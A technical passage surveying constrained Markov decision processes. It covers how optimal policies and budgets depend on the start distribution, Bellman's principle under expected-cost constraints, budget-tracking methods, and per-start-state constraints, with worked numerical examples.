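The estimate is the unused budget multiplied by the constraint's Lagrange multiplier at $\beta_0$. At $\beta=0.1$ the policy leaves 0.24 of the budget unused, and the bound multiplies this by 2, although using most of it could not increase the reward there. The bound obtained from $\beta_0=0.2$ gives the missing interval, from 0 to 0.15.

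With one budget, the start distributions that pass this test lie in a band between two parallel planes. The policy exceeds the budget on one side of the band and leaves too much of it unused on the other. With several budgets, the estimate adds up the unused amounts, each weighted by its budget's Lagrange multiplier.

A designer may instead have a set of plausible start distributions and want the worst regret over all of them. If the set consists of all mixtures of a few candidates, the worst regret may occur at a mixture rather than at a candidate. For example, when $\beta$ ranges from 0 to 0.5, the policy with $q=0.2$ has no regret at either end but a regret of 0.24 at $\beta=0.3$. The dual bound is linear, so its maximum occurs at a candidate, and Tercan and Ozay use that maximum as a safe estimate of the worst regret. In this example it is 0.6, at $\beta=0$. If the set is defined by a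 permitted range for each start probability, it may have too many corners to list, so Tercan and Ozay find the maximum with a linear program.

One linear program can compute the exact worst regret, even though $V^*$ is nonlinear, because the task is to maximise a concave function over a convex set. The program's variables are the mixture weights and the occupancy measure, and its objective is the expected reward minus the policy's own reward. In the two-state example, the solution is $\beta=0.3$, with a regret of 0.24. The program is only slightly larger than the one for the original CMDP. Finding all the start distributions with low regret is harder, because they need not form a convex set.

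### Tests on random problems and a pendulum

Tercan and Ozay generated 100 random CMDPs, each with 100 states, three actions and two constraints. They solved each one for a uniform start distribution and computed the bounds for 150 other start distributions. They grouped these distributions by their total variation distance from the uniform one, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. For instance, a distribution that puts equal probability on 25 of the 100 states is at distance 0.75.

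The pendulum test used the same procedure. Tercan and Ozay divided the pendulum's angle and speed into 50 ranges each, giving 2,500 states, and allowed seven levels of torque. To estimate the transition probabilities, they simulated 100 points from each state. The reward penalises speed and deviation from the upright position, and lies between −16.27 and 0 per step. The energy cost per step is a quarter of the squared torque. Under water, buoyancy cancels half of gravity. They left out the concavity bound, which would have required solving 2,501 CMDPs.

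The table gives the median gap between each upper bound and the true optimal value, as a percentage of that value.

| Problem and bound | Distance 0.25–0.5 | Distance 0.5–0.75 | Distance 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, dual | 0.014 | 0.048 | 0.297 |
| Random, perturbation | 1.988 | 3.692 | 9.108 |
| Random, concavity | 9.006 | 18.703 | 61.241 |
| Pendulum, dual | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Pendulum, perturbation | 0.123 | 0.254 | 0.342 |

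The dual bound was very tight, though the random problems were probably easy cases. Each action in them can lead to about half of all states, so the effect of the start distribution fades quickly. The pendulum is a better test because it moves only to nearby angles and speeds, and its gaps were even smaller. But medians don't show the worst cases, and in the two-state example the bound is 20% too high at $\beta=0.2$.

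Tercan and Ozay then compared three pendulum policies, each optimal for a different start distribution. They drew 100 random start distributions and counted how many gave each policy no violation and a regret of at most 0.01. They counted once using the dual bound and once using the true optimal values.

| Policy optimal for | Share handled, by the bound | True share |
|---|---|---|
| Starts mostly near the top | 0.26 | 0.33 |
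| Starts mostly near the bottom | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Uniform starts | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The bound missed seven of the start distributions that the first policy could handle, but it missed none for the other two policies. Solving the CMDP again to get the true values took about 16 minutes, while using the bound took 0.03 seconds.

The policy for starts near the bottom handled only one start distribution in 100, but it stays within its budgets for more start distributions than the policy for starts near the top, so these shares don't rank the policies by safety. It scored badly because it uses torque too cautiously and loses slightly more reward than the tolerance of 0.01 allows. That tolerance is very strict, given that a single step can lose up to 16.27.

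The policy for starts near the top fails because it uses too much torque. Suppose 5% of its episodes begin away from the top, and it uses 20 extra units of energy in each of those. Average energy use per episode then rises by 1, but would rise by 20 if all episodes began away from the top.

The share for the policy trained on uniform starts may be near one half because the policy uses its whole energy budget under the uniform distribution. Random start distributions scattered evenly around the uniform one should then push its energy use over the budget about half the time. Drawing the 100 start distributions differently could give quite different shares.

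In a last test, Tercan and Ozay took three start distributions that the policy for starts near the top could not handle, and estimated the policy's worst regret over all mixtures of the three. The worst regret was at most 0.29 by the dual bound and at least 0.24 by sampling mixtures. These figures cover only reward. The budgets are simpler to check because the policy's costs are linear in $\beta$, so if it meets its budgets for all three distributions, it meets them for every mixture.

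### Earlier sensitivity results

Most research on how CMDPs respond to changed data concerns changes other than the start distribution. *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes* (Altman and Shwartz, 1991) gave conditions under which the optimal value is continuous in the discount factor. It also studied small changes in the transitions and costs, and the move from a finite to an infinite horizon. *Stability and singular perturbations in constrained Markov decision problems* (Altman and Gaitsgory, 1993) established conditions under which both the optimal value and the optimal policy are stable when costs, transitions or the discount factor change. A continuity result guarantees that a small enough change has a small effect, but Tercan and Ozay wanted a number for the effect of a particular change, which such a result does not give.

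Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, varied the budget and kept the start distribution fixed. They call an optimal policy robust if a small change in the budget requires only a small change in the policy, and they point out that the new optimum may instead be far from the old one.

Their main theorem gives a condition under which it holds. If an optimal policy is changed only in the probabilities with which it randomises, and no state gains an action the policy did not already use there, then the new policy is optimal for a budget equal to its own cost. The proof shows that the old dual solution still certifies the new policy. With a single budget, randomising in one state is enough, so only one probability needs adjusting. In the two-state example at $\beta=0.4$, raising $q$ from 0 to 1 gives the optimal policies for all budgets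 from 0.2 to 0.4.

This also explains where Tercan and Ozay's dual bound is exact. Between $\beta=0.3$ and $\beta=0.6$, some value of $q$ uses exactly the whole budget, so the old dual solution also certifies the policy with that $q$. At $\beta=0.2$, even always moving leaves budget unused. The bound is exact for the adjusted policy, but the unadjusted policy with $q=0.2$ uses exactly the whole budget only at $\beta=0.5$ and has some regret everywhere else between 0.3 and 0.5.

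### Requirements of the method

The dual bound holds only if $(\lambda_0,W_0)$ satisfies the dual constraint for every state and action. Checking this requires a known model with a finite number of states. The pendulum has continuous angles and speeds, so the results hold for the 2,500-state approximation but not necessarily for the pendulum itself.

A learned approximation of $W_0$ may violate some of the constraints. If the largest violation is at most $\eta$, adding $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ to the approximation in every state makes it satisfy all of them, but raises the bound by the same amount. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\eta=0.01$, the bound rises by 1, which would be much larger than the small gaps in Tercan and Ozay's tests.

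The transitions must also stay the same, because they appear in the dual constraints. If they change, the old dual solution may need the same kind of repair, and the policy's rewards and costs must be recomputed. Tercan and Ozay leave changed transitions to future work.

Finding a good policy is harder still when the transitions are uncertain. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* studies policies that must meet the budget under the worst model in a set around a nominal one. Strong duality fails in this problem, so the best dual bound can differ from the true optimum, and the usual methods that adjust a multiplier during training do not apply.

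Experiments on such changes have focused mainly on reward. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests diabetes controllers on patients whose physiology differs from the training model, and describes whether safety constraints still hold under such shifts as largely unexplored.

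## Why reaching a state differs from starting there

Start distributions matter even when every episode begins in the same state. After the first random transition, episodes are in different states but still share one budget. A policy that is optimal from the first state may therefore not be optimal from a state it reaches, which cannot happen in an MDP without a budget.

### Haviv's example

Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed this with an example about long-run averages. The process starts in state x and moves with probability 0.5 to chain 1, a set of states that it never leaves, and with probability 0.5 to state y. The agent's only decision is at y, where action a leads to chain 2 and action b leads to chain 3. Some states in the chains are "bad", and the expected share of time spent in them must not exceed 0.125.

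| Chain | Entered | Reward per step | Share of time in bad states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | by chance from x | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | by action a at y | 10 | at most 0.05 |
| 3 | by action b at y | 20 | 0.1 |

If the process starts at x, choosing b would give an expected share of $0.5\cdot 0.2+0.5\cdot 0.1=0.15$, which exceeds the limit, so the agent must choose a. If the process starts at y instead, b gives a share of only 0.1 and earns twice as much as a. The best action at y therefore depends on whether the process started there or arrived from x. Randomising does not remove the conflict. If chain 2's share is below 0.05, the agent can sometimes choose b after starting at x, but never more than half the time.

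This conflicts with Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that the later decisions of an optimal policy are also optimal for whatever state the earlier ones lead to. Without a limit, the principle holds because switching to a better continuation from y would also raise the value from x. In Haviv's example, b is a better continuation from y, but switching to it breaks the limit from x. Backward induction, which solves the last step first and works back, fails for the same reason. McMahan (2024) explains in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that the value of a decision under a constraint may depend on the costs of earlier decisions and of decisions in other branches.

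The transition out of x acts as a start distribution over chain 1 and y. If it led to chain 1 with probability $p$ instead of 0.5, choosing b would give a share of $0.1+0.1p$, which is within the limit when $p\le 0.25$. Haviv's model has several chains because in a unichain model the long-run average would not depend on the start state.

An agent that replans at y with the original limit would choose b and so exceed the limit as measured from x. Replanning can also make an agent too cautious. In the two-state example with $d=0.5$, always moving is the best plan if a coin toss decides whether the agent starts in L or R. But an agent that lands in L and replans with the same limit would stay there and get no reward.

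### A changed limit at y

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reply that a policy optimal from x can also be optimal from y if the problem at y has a different limit. The half of the episodes that enter chain 1 contribute 0.1 to the average. This leaves 0.025 of the 0.125 limit at x for the half that reach y, so the limit at y is $0.025/0.5=0.05$. Action b exceeds this limit, so a is optimal from y as well as from x.

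In general, suppose the process reaches y with probability $p$ and has an expected cost of $k$ in the other branches. The limit at y is then

$$d_y=\frac{d-(1-p)\,k}{p}.$$

With this limit the substitution works again, because any continuation from y that earned more reward and stayed within $d_y$ would also improve the policy from x and keep it within $d$.

Chong and colleagues derive the result from a Bellman equation for penalised rewards, but Haviv's example does not satisfy their conditions. They require the long-run average of the reward plus $\lambda$ times the unused part of the limit to be the same in every chain the policy can reach. For any $\lambda\ge 0$, it is $-0.075\lambda$ in chain 1 and at least 10 in chain 2. The substitution argument does not need this condition, so the limit of 0.05 is still correct.

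Whether it is also reasonable depends on the purpose of the limit. Chong and colleagues doubt that Haviv would accept it, and they quote Shapiro's definition of time consistency, under which decisions should not depend on events that can no longer happen. An agent at y will never enter chain 1, yet chain 1 is the reason it is not allowed to choose b. If the limit applies to a thousand machines running at once, about half of them are in chain 1, and the machines at y have to make up for them. If there is only one episode, that justification is much weaker.

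### Squander or save

Chong and colleagues' second example, "squander or save", shows how loose a changed limit can become. A person wins a lottery with a small probability $\varepsilon$. A winner can squander the money or save it, and a loser can buy a yacht or save. The expected frequency of being broke must not exceed 0.3. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, give a two-stage version with these numbers:

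| Outcome | Choice | Reward | Probability of going broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | squander | 50 | 1 |
| Win | save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose | buy a yacht | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lose | save | 10 | 0.2 |

If losers save, the limit for winners is

$$\frac{0.3-0.2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}=0.2+\frac{0.1}{\varepsilon}.$$

At $\varepsilon=0.01$ this is 10.2, and no probability can exceed 1. The constraint therefore allows a winner to go broke with certainty, because wins are too rare to affect the average much.

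At $\varepsilon=0.1$, squandering after a win and saving after a loss gives a 0.28 probability of going broke and a reward of 14. Saving in both cases gives a probability of 0.185 and a reward of 12. Chow and Pavone add the remaining risk limit to the state and report that saving in both cases is then optimal. This is wrong because the first policy also stays within the risk limit of 0.3 and earns more. Adding the remaining limit to the state does not change which policies the original constraint allows, so squandering after a win is still allowed.

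The loose limit in this example depends on ruling out random choices. A yacht adds 10 to the reward and 0.2 to the risk, or 50 of reward per unit of risk. Squandering adds 20 to the reward and 0.95 to the risk, or about 21 per unit. If losers may randomise, the best policy at $\varepsilon=0.1$ is to save after a win and buy the yacht about 64% of the time after a loss. This policy earns 17.75, and the winner's limit falls to 0.05. If squandering earned more than 77.5, it would be the better use of the spare risk, and randomising would not help.

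### Limits on every sample path

Haviv's remedy is to require the limit to hold on each sample path, or each course the process may take, instead of in expectation. Ross and Varadarajan (1991) had already studied this problem in *Multichain Markov decision processes with a sample path constraint*, maximising the expected long-run average reward while keeping the long-run average cost within its limit with probability one.

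Under sample-path constraints, a policy is feasible from x exactly when it is feasible from every state it can reach from x. The limit is the same at x and y, and the probabilities of the branches don't affect feasibility as long as they are positive. A lottery winner can therefore no longer squander money, however rare wins are. In another of Chong and colleagues' examples, winners and losers both decide whether to buy a yacht, and only winners may buy one because only they can afford it.

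As Haviv notes, however, the remedy leaves no feasible policy in his example. Half of all paths enter chain 1, where the share of bad states is 0.2, and no decision can prevent this. *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* (Piunovskiy, 2006) states that constraints that must hold with probability one often have no feasible policy. Such constraints are better suited to resource allocation, where the agent knows how much of the resource each action will use.

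### Limits only on what decisions control

Chong and colleagues conclude that a constraint should cover only the consequences of decisions. In Haviv's example, they would apply the 0.125 limit separately to chains 2 and 3 and set no limit for chain 1, because the agent cannot influence whether the process goes there. Action b is then feasible and optimal from both x and y.

This resolves the conflict by giving up the original constraint, because the expected share of bad states from x is now 0.15, above the limit of 0.125. If the limit represents a real capacity, such as the number of breakdowns a repair shop can handle, the shop is overloaded even though some of the breakdowns were unavoidable. The proposal makes more sense if the limit is a standard for judging the decision at y.

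It also requires the designer to work out which costs each decision controls. Suppose an action at x could raise or lower the probability of entering chain 1. Chain 1 would then need some limit, or the agent could enter it whenever doing so increased its expected reward. But a separate limit of 0.125 for chain 1 would rule out every policy with any chance of entering it.

### Dividing an expected budget among the next states

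A different repair keeps the original constraint and records the changed limit in the state. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describes it for problems with a fixed number of steps. The state becomes a pair $(s,b)$, where $b$ is the expected cost that the agent may still incur from $s$ onwards. Along with its action, the agent picks a budget $b'_{s'}$ for each possible next state. With discounting, the best reward satisfies

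$$\begin{aligned}
V^*(s,b)=\max_{a,\,b'}\;&\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s',b'_{s'})\Big]\\
\text{subject to}\;\;&c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b'_{s'}\le b .
\end{aligned}$$

The value is $-\infty$ if $b$ is below the minimum cost $m(s)$. An agent that randomises also divides $b$ among the actions it may draw.

If the agent stays within the budget for each next state, the inequality keeps its expected cost from $s$ within $b$. Conversely, for any policy whose expected cost is at most $b$, the agent can set each $b'_{s'}$ to that policy's expected cost from $s'$. The new problem therefore has the same best reward as the old one. In Haviv's example, chain 1 needs a budget of 0.2, and the constraint $0.5\cdot 0.2+0.5\,b'_y\le 0.125$ leaves at most 0.05 for y.

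Piunovskiy credits this version to Chen and Blankenship's *Dynamic programming equations for discounted constrained stochastic control* (2004). Chen and Feinberg's *Non-randomized policies for constrained Markov decision processes* (2007) also uses dynamic programming, with expected discounted costs, to construct optimal policies that do not randomise.

Piunovskiy and Mao (2000), in *Constrained Markovian decision processes*, leave the budget undivided. Their state is a pair consisting of the probability distribution over the original states and the expected remaining budget. An episode begins at $(\beta,d)$. After one step, $\beta$ becomes the distribution of the next state, and $d$ becomes $(d-c)/\gamma$, where $c$ is the expected cost of that step. Bellman's principle holds for these pairs. In Haviv's example, action a is optimal for an even split between chain 1 and y with a limit of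 0.125, and the conflict appears only when y is considered alone. The drawback is that the new state contains a probability for every original state.

Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, need only one extra number per constraint, a budget. They call a solution time consistent if, from any later step, the rest of it is still optimal for every state and budget the agent might have. The budget may rise or fall after each random event, as long as its expected change is zero. At the end, the cost must be within the final budget with probability one.

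Carpentier and colleagues give the example of a dam whose manager sells electricity for twelve periods and must finish with the reservoir at least half full with probability 0.9, which leaves a budget of 0.1 for the probability of failure. If the first period is equally likely to be wet or dry, the manager could allow a failure probability of 0.02 after a wet period and 0.18 after a dry one. This solution is time consistent by their definition but would not be by Shapiro's, because the 0.18 depends on what would have happened after a wet period.

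Carpentier and colleagues also show that fixing the multiplier $\lambda$ does not ensure time consistency. The resulting policy maximises the penalised reward from every state, but $\lambda$ was correct only for the original start state and budget. From a later state, the same budget usually requires a different $\lambda$.

Choosing the budgets for the next states can be hard if the policy must be deterministic. McMahan shows that even a single update of the equation above is NP-hard when each next state has only two possible budgets, because the choice resembles a knapsack problem with indivisible items. His 2025 algorithm rounds the budgets and, for a fixed number of constraints, finds in polynomial time a policy that earns at least the optimal reward and exceeds each budget by at most a chosen $\varepsilon$. For a single constraint, his 2024 paper instead records the reward still to be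 earned and minimises the cost, so rounding slightly reduces the reward but keeps the policy within budget.

### Tracking the budget that is actually left

An agent can instead subtract the costs it actually incurs. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add a number $z$ to the state, which starts at $d$ and changes by

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ expresses the remainder in the units of the next step. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $d=1$, a cost of 0.4 at the first step leaves 0.6, which covers a cost of 1.2 at the second. Piunovskiy had used the same update in 2006. If $z$ falls below zero, the agent incurs an infinite penalty. Costs cannot be negative in this model, so once $z$ is negative, it stays negative for the rest of the episode.

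This gives an ordinary MDP, for which Bellman's principle holds. But it requires the total discounted cost to stay within $d$ with probability one, which is stricter than a limit on expected cost. One episode can no longer use budget that another leaves unused. Suppose every episode of the two-state example starts in L and $d=0.75$. Moving in half the episodes meets the expected budget exactly, but those episodes cost 1, so under the stricter constraint the agent must always stay. With $d=0.3$, no policy satisfies the stricter constraint if any episodes start in L.

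When a policy can depend on the remaining budget as well as the state, the start probabilities no longer affect the best policy, because it is optimal for every feasible combination of the two. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar result for a budget that the agent must never exceed. A deterministic policy can be optimal there if it uses the accumulated cost as well as the current state, but the current state alone is not enough.

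Piunovskiy compares the two kinds of budget in a single-server queue where fast service costs extra and customers who arrive while the server is busy are lost. If total spending on fast service must stay within its limit with probability one, the only optimal policy is to use fast service whenever the server is busy and the remaining money covers it. If only expected discounted spending is limited, many policies are typically optimal.

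Sootla and colleagues tested their method on simulated control tasks, including swinging up a pendulum. For that task, they added $z$ to three standard training algorithms and ran 100 test episodes for each of five training runs. All the policies trained with $z$ stayed within budget in every episode, while methods that constrain the average exceeded it in some. The test cannot confirm that a policy stays within budget with probability exactly one. If a policy exceeded the budget once in a thousand episodes on average, 500 episodes would include no violation about 60% of the time.

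On a double pendulum, two methods that constrain average cost learned to share the budget between start states, favouring reward from some and safety from others. They met the budget on average, but their costs varied widely between episodes. Removing $z$, which tracks the remaining budget, from the state while keeping the penalty made the policy leave much of the budget unused and perform far worse. On the single pendulum, removing $z$ made little difference, because all test episodes began near the same position and so had similar remaining budgets at each step. A test with a narrow start distribution can therefore hide the benefit of tracking the budget.

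In practice, Sootla and colleagues replace the infinite penalty with a finite one, so the guarantee is only approximate. On the double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced violations, but some returned at penalties of 10,000 and above, probably for numerical reasons. In a harder navigation task, a few episodes also exceeded the budget. The method does not prevent violations during training.

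### How the start distribution divides the budget

Dividing an expected budget among the next states keeps the original constraint, so $\beta$ must still matter somewhere. To find out where, treat the draw of the start state as a first transition with no reward, cost or discounting. Write $V^*(s,b)$ for the best reward from $s$ with budget $b$, allowing randomisation. Then

$$V^*(\beta,d)=\max_b\;\sum_s\beta(s)\,V^*(s,b_s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_s\beta(s)\,b_s\le d .$$

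To prove this, let $b_s$ be the cost value from each $s$ under any policy within the budget. The weighted budgets then add up to at most $d$, and the policy earns at most $V^*(s,b_s)$ from each start. Conversely, for any division that satisfies the inequality, a combined policy can follow the best policy for each start state and its budget. The combined policy may need to remember where the episode began, but some stationary policy has the same expected reward and cost for this $\beta$.

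The functions $V^*(s,b)$ do not depend on $\beta$. When $b_s$ rises by a small amount, the overall budget used and the reward gained are both weighted by $\beta(s)$. The weight cancels, so the reward per unit of budget from each start state does not depend on how common that start is. Budget should go first to the starts where it adds the most reward per unit, and $\beta$ determines how soon it runs out. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the reward per unit at the point where the budget runs out.

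In the two-state example with $\gamma=0$ and $d=0.3$, when the budget binds, the best division allocates none of it to R and $b_L=0.3/\beta$ to each episode from L. The policy uses all of $b_L$ by moving with probability $q=2b_L-1$.

| $\beta$ | Budget for each episode from L | Best $q$ | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

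These policies and rewards match the ones found earlier without dividing the budget.

Dividing the budget differently can lower the expected reward. Brahmanage and Kumar's initial budgets at $\beta=0.5$ are 0.55 for L and 0.05 for R. With these budgets, the agent can move from L only a tenth of the time and the 0.05 for R goes unused, so the expected reward is 0.55 instead of 0.6.

The rule "move with probability $2b-1$" is optimal for every $\beta$ in the table, so the designer does not need a new policy when $\beta$ changes. But setting the initial budget still requires knowing $\beta$. If the designer assumes $\beta=0.4$, each episode from L gets a budget of 0.75. If half of all episodes actually start at L, the average cost is 0.375, which exceeds the overall budget of 0.3 even though every episode follows the rule.

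## Requiring the budget to hold from every start state

A designer who does not know $\beta$ cannot divide an average budget correctly among the start states, but can impose the stricter requirement that the budget hold for every start distribution in a set, from every start state, or at every step.

### From one start distribution to every step

In the two-state example with $\gamma=0$, suppose the budget is 0.6 and 60% of episodes start in L. The agent may move less often under a stricter requirement.

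| The budget of 0.6 must hold | Highest possible $q$ | Expected reward at $\beta=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| on average, at $\beta=0.6$ | 1 | 1 |
| on average, for every $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| from L and from R separately | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| at every step, with certainty | 0 | 0.4 |

A policy that meets the requirement in one row also meets those in the rows above.

Checking a given policy against the second row takes only two calculations, even though the row covers infinitely many start distributions. With $q=0.5$, the cost is 0.15 at $\beta=0.2$ and 0.6 at $\beta=0.8$. A fixed policy's cost is linear in $\beta$, so every $\beta$ between 0.2 and 0.8 gives a cost between these two. Likewise, for any polytope of start distributions, a policy that stays within the budget at the corners stays within it throughout the polytope.

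If the designer allows every start distribution, the corners are the distributions that put all the probability on a single state. The requirement is then

$$V_c^\pi(s)\le d\quad\text{for every possible start state } s,$$

which is the per-start constraint. In the example it means $0.5+0.5q\le 0.6$, so $q$ can be at most 0.2.

A designer may also know only that no single start state is very common. Suppose there are ten start states and none has a probability above 0.2. The worst distribution then gives probability 0.2 to each of the five starts where the policy's expected cost is highest, so the policy satisfies the constraint if its average cost over those five is within the budget.

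The words "with certainty" matter in the last row because a limit on the expected cost at each step, one of the formulations that Wachi and colleagues survey, still averages over the start states. In the example, where only the first step counts, such a limit is the same requirement as in the first row. The size of the limit also matters, since a limit of 0.6 per step would allow a total of 6 over ten steps. To be as strict as a budget on the total, the limit at each step has to be whatever is left of the budget. Wachi and colleagues prove that this version is equivalent to keeping the total cost of every episode within the budget.

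Research on "robust" constrained reinforcement learning usually addresses uncertainty about the transition probabilities rather than the start distribution $\beta$. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) and *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) both consider the worst case over a set of transition probabilities, but they average the resulting values over one fixed start distribution. In principle, a designer can also cover uncertainty about $\beta$ by again treating the draw of the start state as a first transition, so that uncertainty about $\beta$ becomes uncertainty about that transition.

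### Feasibility and price with one cost

With a single cost, some policy meets the per-start constraint if and only if

$$\max_s m(s)\le d,$$

where the maximum runs over the possible start states. The condition is sufficient because the cost-minimising policy attains $m(s)$ from every state at once. The start distribution now matters only in determining which starts are possible. In the two-state example $m(L)=0.5$, so the earlier budget of 0.3 is too low.

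With $d=0.6$ and $\beta=0.6$, the averaged constraint lets the agent always move, for a reward of 1. The per-start constraint limits $q$ to 0.2, which lowers the reward to $0.6\cdot 0.2+0.4=0.52$. The reward falls by 0.48 because the per-start constraint prevents start states from sharing a budget. Episodes from R each have a budget of 0.6 but cannot use any of it, which leaves an average of $0.4\cdot 0.6=0.24$ unused. Under the averaged constraint, the agent can use this budget in L, where each unit yields 2 units of reward.

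The expected return lost by requiring the budget to hold from every start state depends on $\beta$, even though the per-start policy does not. The loss is $0.8\beta$ for $\beta \le 0.6$ and $1.2(1-\beta)$ for larger $\beta$, so it is highest at $\beta=0.6$ and zero when all episodes start in the same state. There is little reason to accept this loss if the cost is a fleet's energy bill, because only the total matters. The requirement is easier to justify if the cost is the risk to a patient and the start state is the patient's condition on arrival, because low risk for one patient does not compensate another for high risk.

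Ma and colleagues prove that if every start state is feasible, a policy that meets the per-start constraint also meets the averaged one. They also state that, under convexity assumptions, the best policy under the per-start constraint earns at least as much reward as the best policy under the averaged constraint. Both results can hold only if the two best policies earn equal reward, since the averaged constraint allows every policy that the per-start constraint allows, and possibly more. The two-state example does not satisfy the convexity assumptions, and there the per-start constraint lowers the best achievable reward.

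### When two costs clash

With several costs, every start state can be feasible on its own while no stationary policy meets the budgets from all of them. Suppose episodes start in A or B, and both lead to C. An episode from A incurs 0.5 units of the first cost on the way, and an episode from B incurs 0.5 units of the second. In C the agent incurs one unit of the first cost with probability $z$ and otherwise one unit of the second. The budget for each cost is 0.8, and there is no discounting.

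From A, the first budget requires $0.5+z\le 0.8$ and the second requires $1-z\le 0.8$. From B, the requirements are $z\le 0.8$ and $0.5+(1-z)\le 0.8$.

| Start | Values of $z$ within both budgets |
|---|---|
| Always A | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Always B | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| A or B with equal probability | 0.45 to 0.55 |

No value of $z$ works for both A and B. Every start distribution has a stationary policy that meets the averaged constraint, but each policy covers only a narrow range of distributions. For example, the policy with $z=0.5$ stays within both budgets when between 40% and 60% of episodes start in A. A designer would need at least five stationary policies to cover all distributions.

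This cannot happen with one cost, because lowering the cost from one state never requires raising it from another. Here, lowering the first cost in C raises the second. An agent that remembers where it started avoids this conflict by using $z=0.25$ after A and $z=0.75$ after B.

### The best stationary policy can still depend on β

Even with a single cost and no clash, the per-start constraint does not always restore a uniformly optimal stationary policy. Suppose episodes can start at A or C. Any action at A leads to C, and any action at C ends the episode. In both states the agent can take a safe action, which has no reward or cost, or a risky one. The risky action costs 1 in either state and earns 3 at A and 1 at C. The budget is 0.5 from each start, again without discounting.

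Let $p$ and $z$ be the probabilities of taking the risky action at A and at C. The constraint from A is $p+z\le 0.5$, and the constraint from C, $z\le 0.5$, follows from it. If a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes start at A, the expected reward is

$$\alpha(3p+z)+(1-\alpha)z=3\alpha p+z .$$

A unit of risk is worth $3\alpha$ at A, because only some episodes pass through A, and 1 at C, because every episode passes through C. The best policy therefore takes all its risk at C when $\alpha$ is below 1/3 and all of it at A when $\alpha$ is above 1/3.

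| Share of episodes starting at A | Reward with $p=0.5$, $z=0$ | Reward with $p=0$, $z=0.5$ | Reward if the agent remembers its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Both stationary policies satisfy the constraint for every start distribution, so changing $\alpha$ can no longer make them exceed the budget. It can still make them suboptimal, because the constraint from A links two states that the agent visits with different frequencies, and these frequencies depend on where episodes begin.

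### Policies that depend on the start state

An agent that remembers its start state can take the risky action half the time at A. At C, it can take the risky action half the time if it started there and never if it started at A. This policy earns 1.5 from A and 0.5 from C, the highest rewards possible from those starts, so it is optimal for every $\alpha$.

The same construction works in general. Under the per-start constraint, each start state has its own CMDP with its own budget, and some stationary policy solves it. The agent looks up the policy for its start state and follows it until the episode ends. Remembering the start state brought no benefit under the averaged constraint.

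The drawback, as Tercan and Ozay point out, is that each possible start state needs its own CMDP. For their pendulum, that could mean solving 2,500 CMDPs.

Insisting on one stationary policy does not make the work easier. Each start $i$ has its own occupancy measure $x_i$, and a shared policy must have the same action probabilities under all of them. For any two starts $i$ and $j$ this means

$$x_i(s,a)\,x_j(s)=x_j(s,a)\,x_i(s)\quad\text{for every } s,a.$$

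These equations contain products of unknowns, so the problem is no longer a linear program. Checking a given stationary policy is still easy, because solving one system of linear equations gives its cost values from all states.

A start-dependent policy also gives a weaker guarantee about the middle of an episode. A stationary policy that meets the budget from every state has an expected future cost of at most $d$ wherever the agent is, but a start-dependent policy is guaranteed to meet the budget only from the start. For example, if one in ten episodes from A reached C and the rest cost nothing, a budget of 0.5 from A would allow an expected cost of 5 from C onwards.

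### Testing actions one state at a time

To keep a single stationary policy without solving the coupled problem, a designer can accept a stricter test. Chang, in *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality*, sets a separate budget for each start state, equal to the cost value $V_c^\pi(s)$ of some reference policy $\pi$. At least one policy always meets these budgets, namely the reference policy. An action $a$ passes the test in state $s$ if

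$$c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_c^\pi(s')\le V_c^\pi(s).$$

In other words, taking $a$ once and then following the reference policy must cost no more than following the reference policy from the outset. Applying this argument repeatedly shows that any policy that uses only these actions stays within the budget from every start state. The designer can remove all other actions and solve the remaining problem as an ordinary MDP, which has a uniformly optimal policy.

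That policy is the best among those that pass the test, but the test can reject better ones. In the example with A and C, suppose the reference policy takes the safe action at A and the risky one at C, so that it costs 1 from either start. The risky action at A fails the test because following it with the reference policy would cost 2 in total. The best remaining policy earns 1 from A, while taking the risky action at A and the safe one at C also costs 1 from A but earns 3. Chang therefore describes the value found this way as a lower bound. His procedure for improving it repeats the test with the new policy's costs and any unused budget, but no budget is unused here, so the procedure yields no improvement.

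### When the budget is zero

When costs cannot be negative and the budget is zero, the test rejects no action that a feasible policy uses. Such a policy has a cost value of zero from every start state, so in the states it visits, it takes only actions that have zero cost and lead only to states from which the agent can continue at zero cost. All such actions pass the test.

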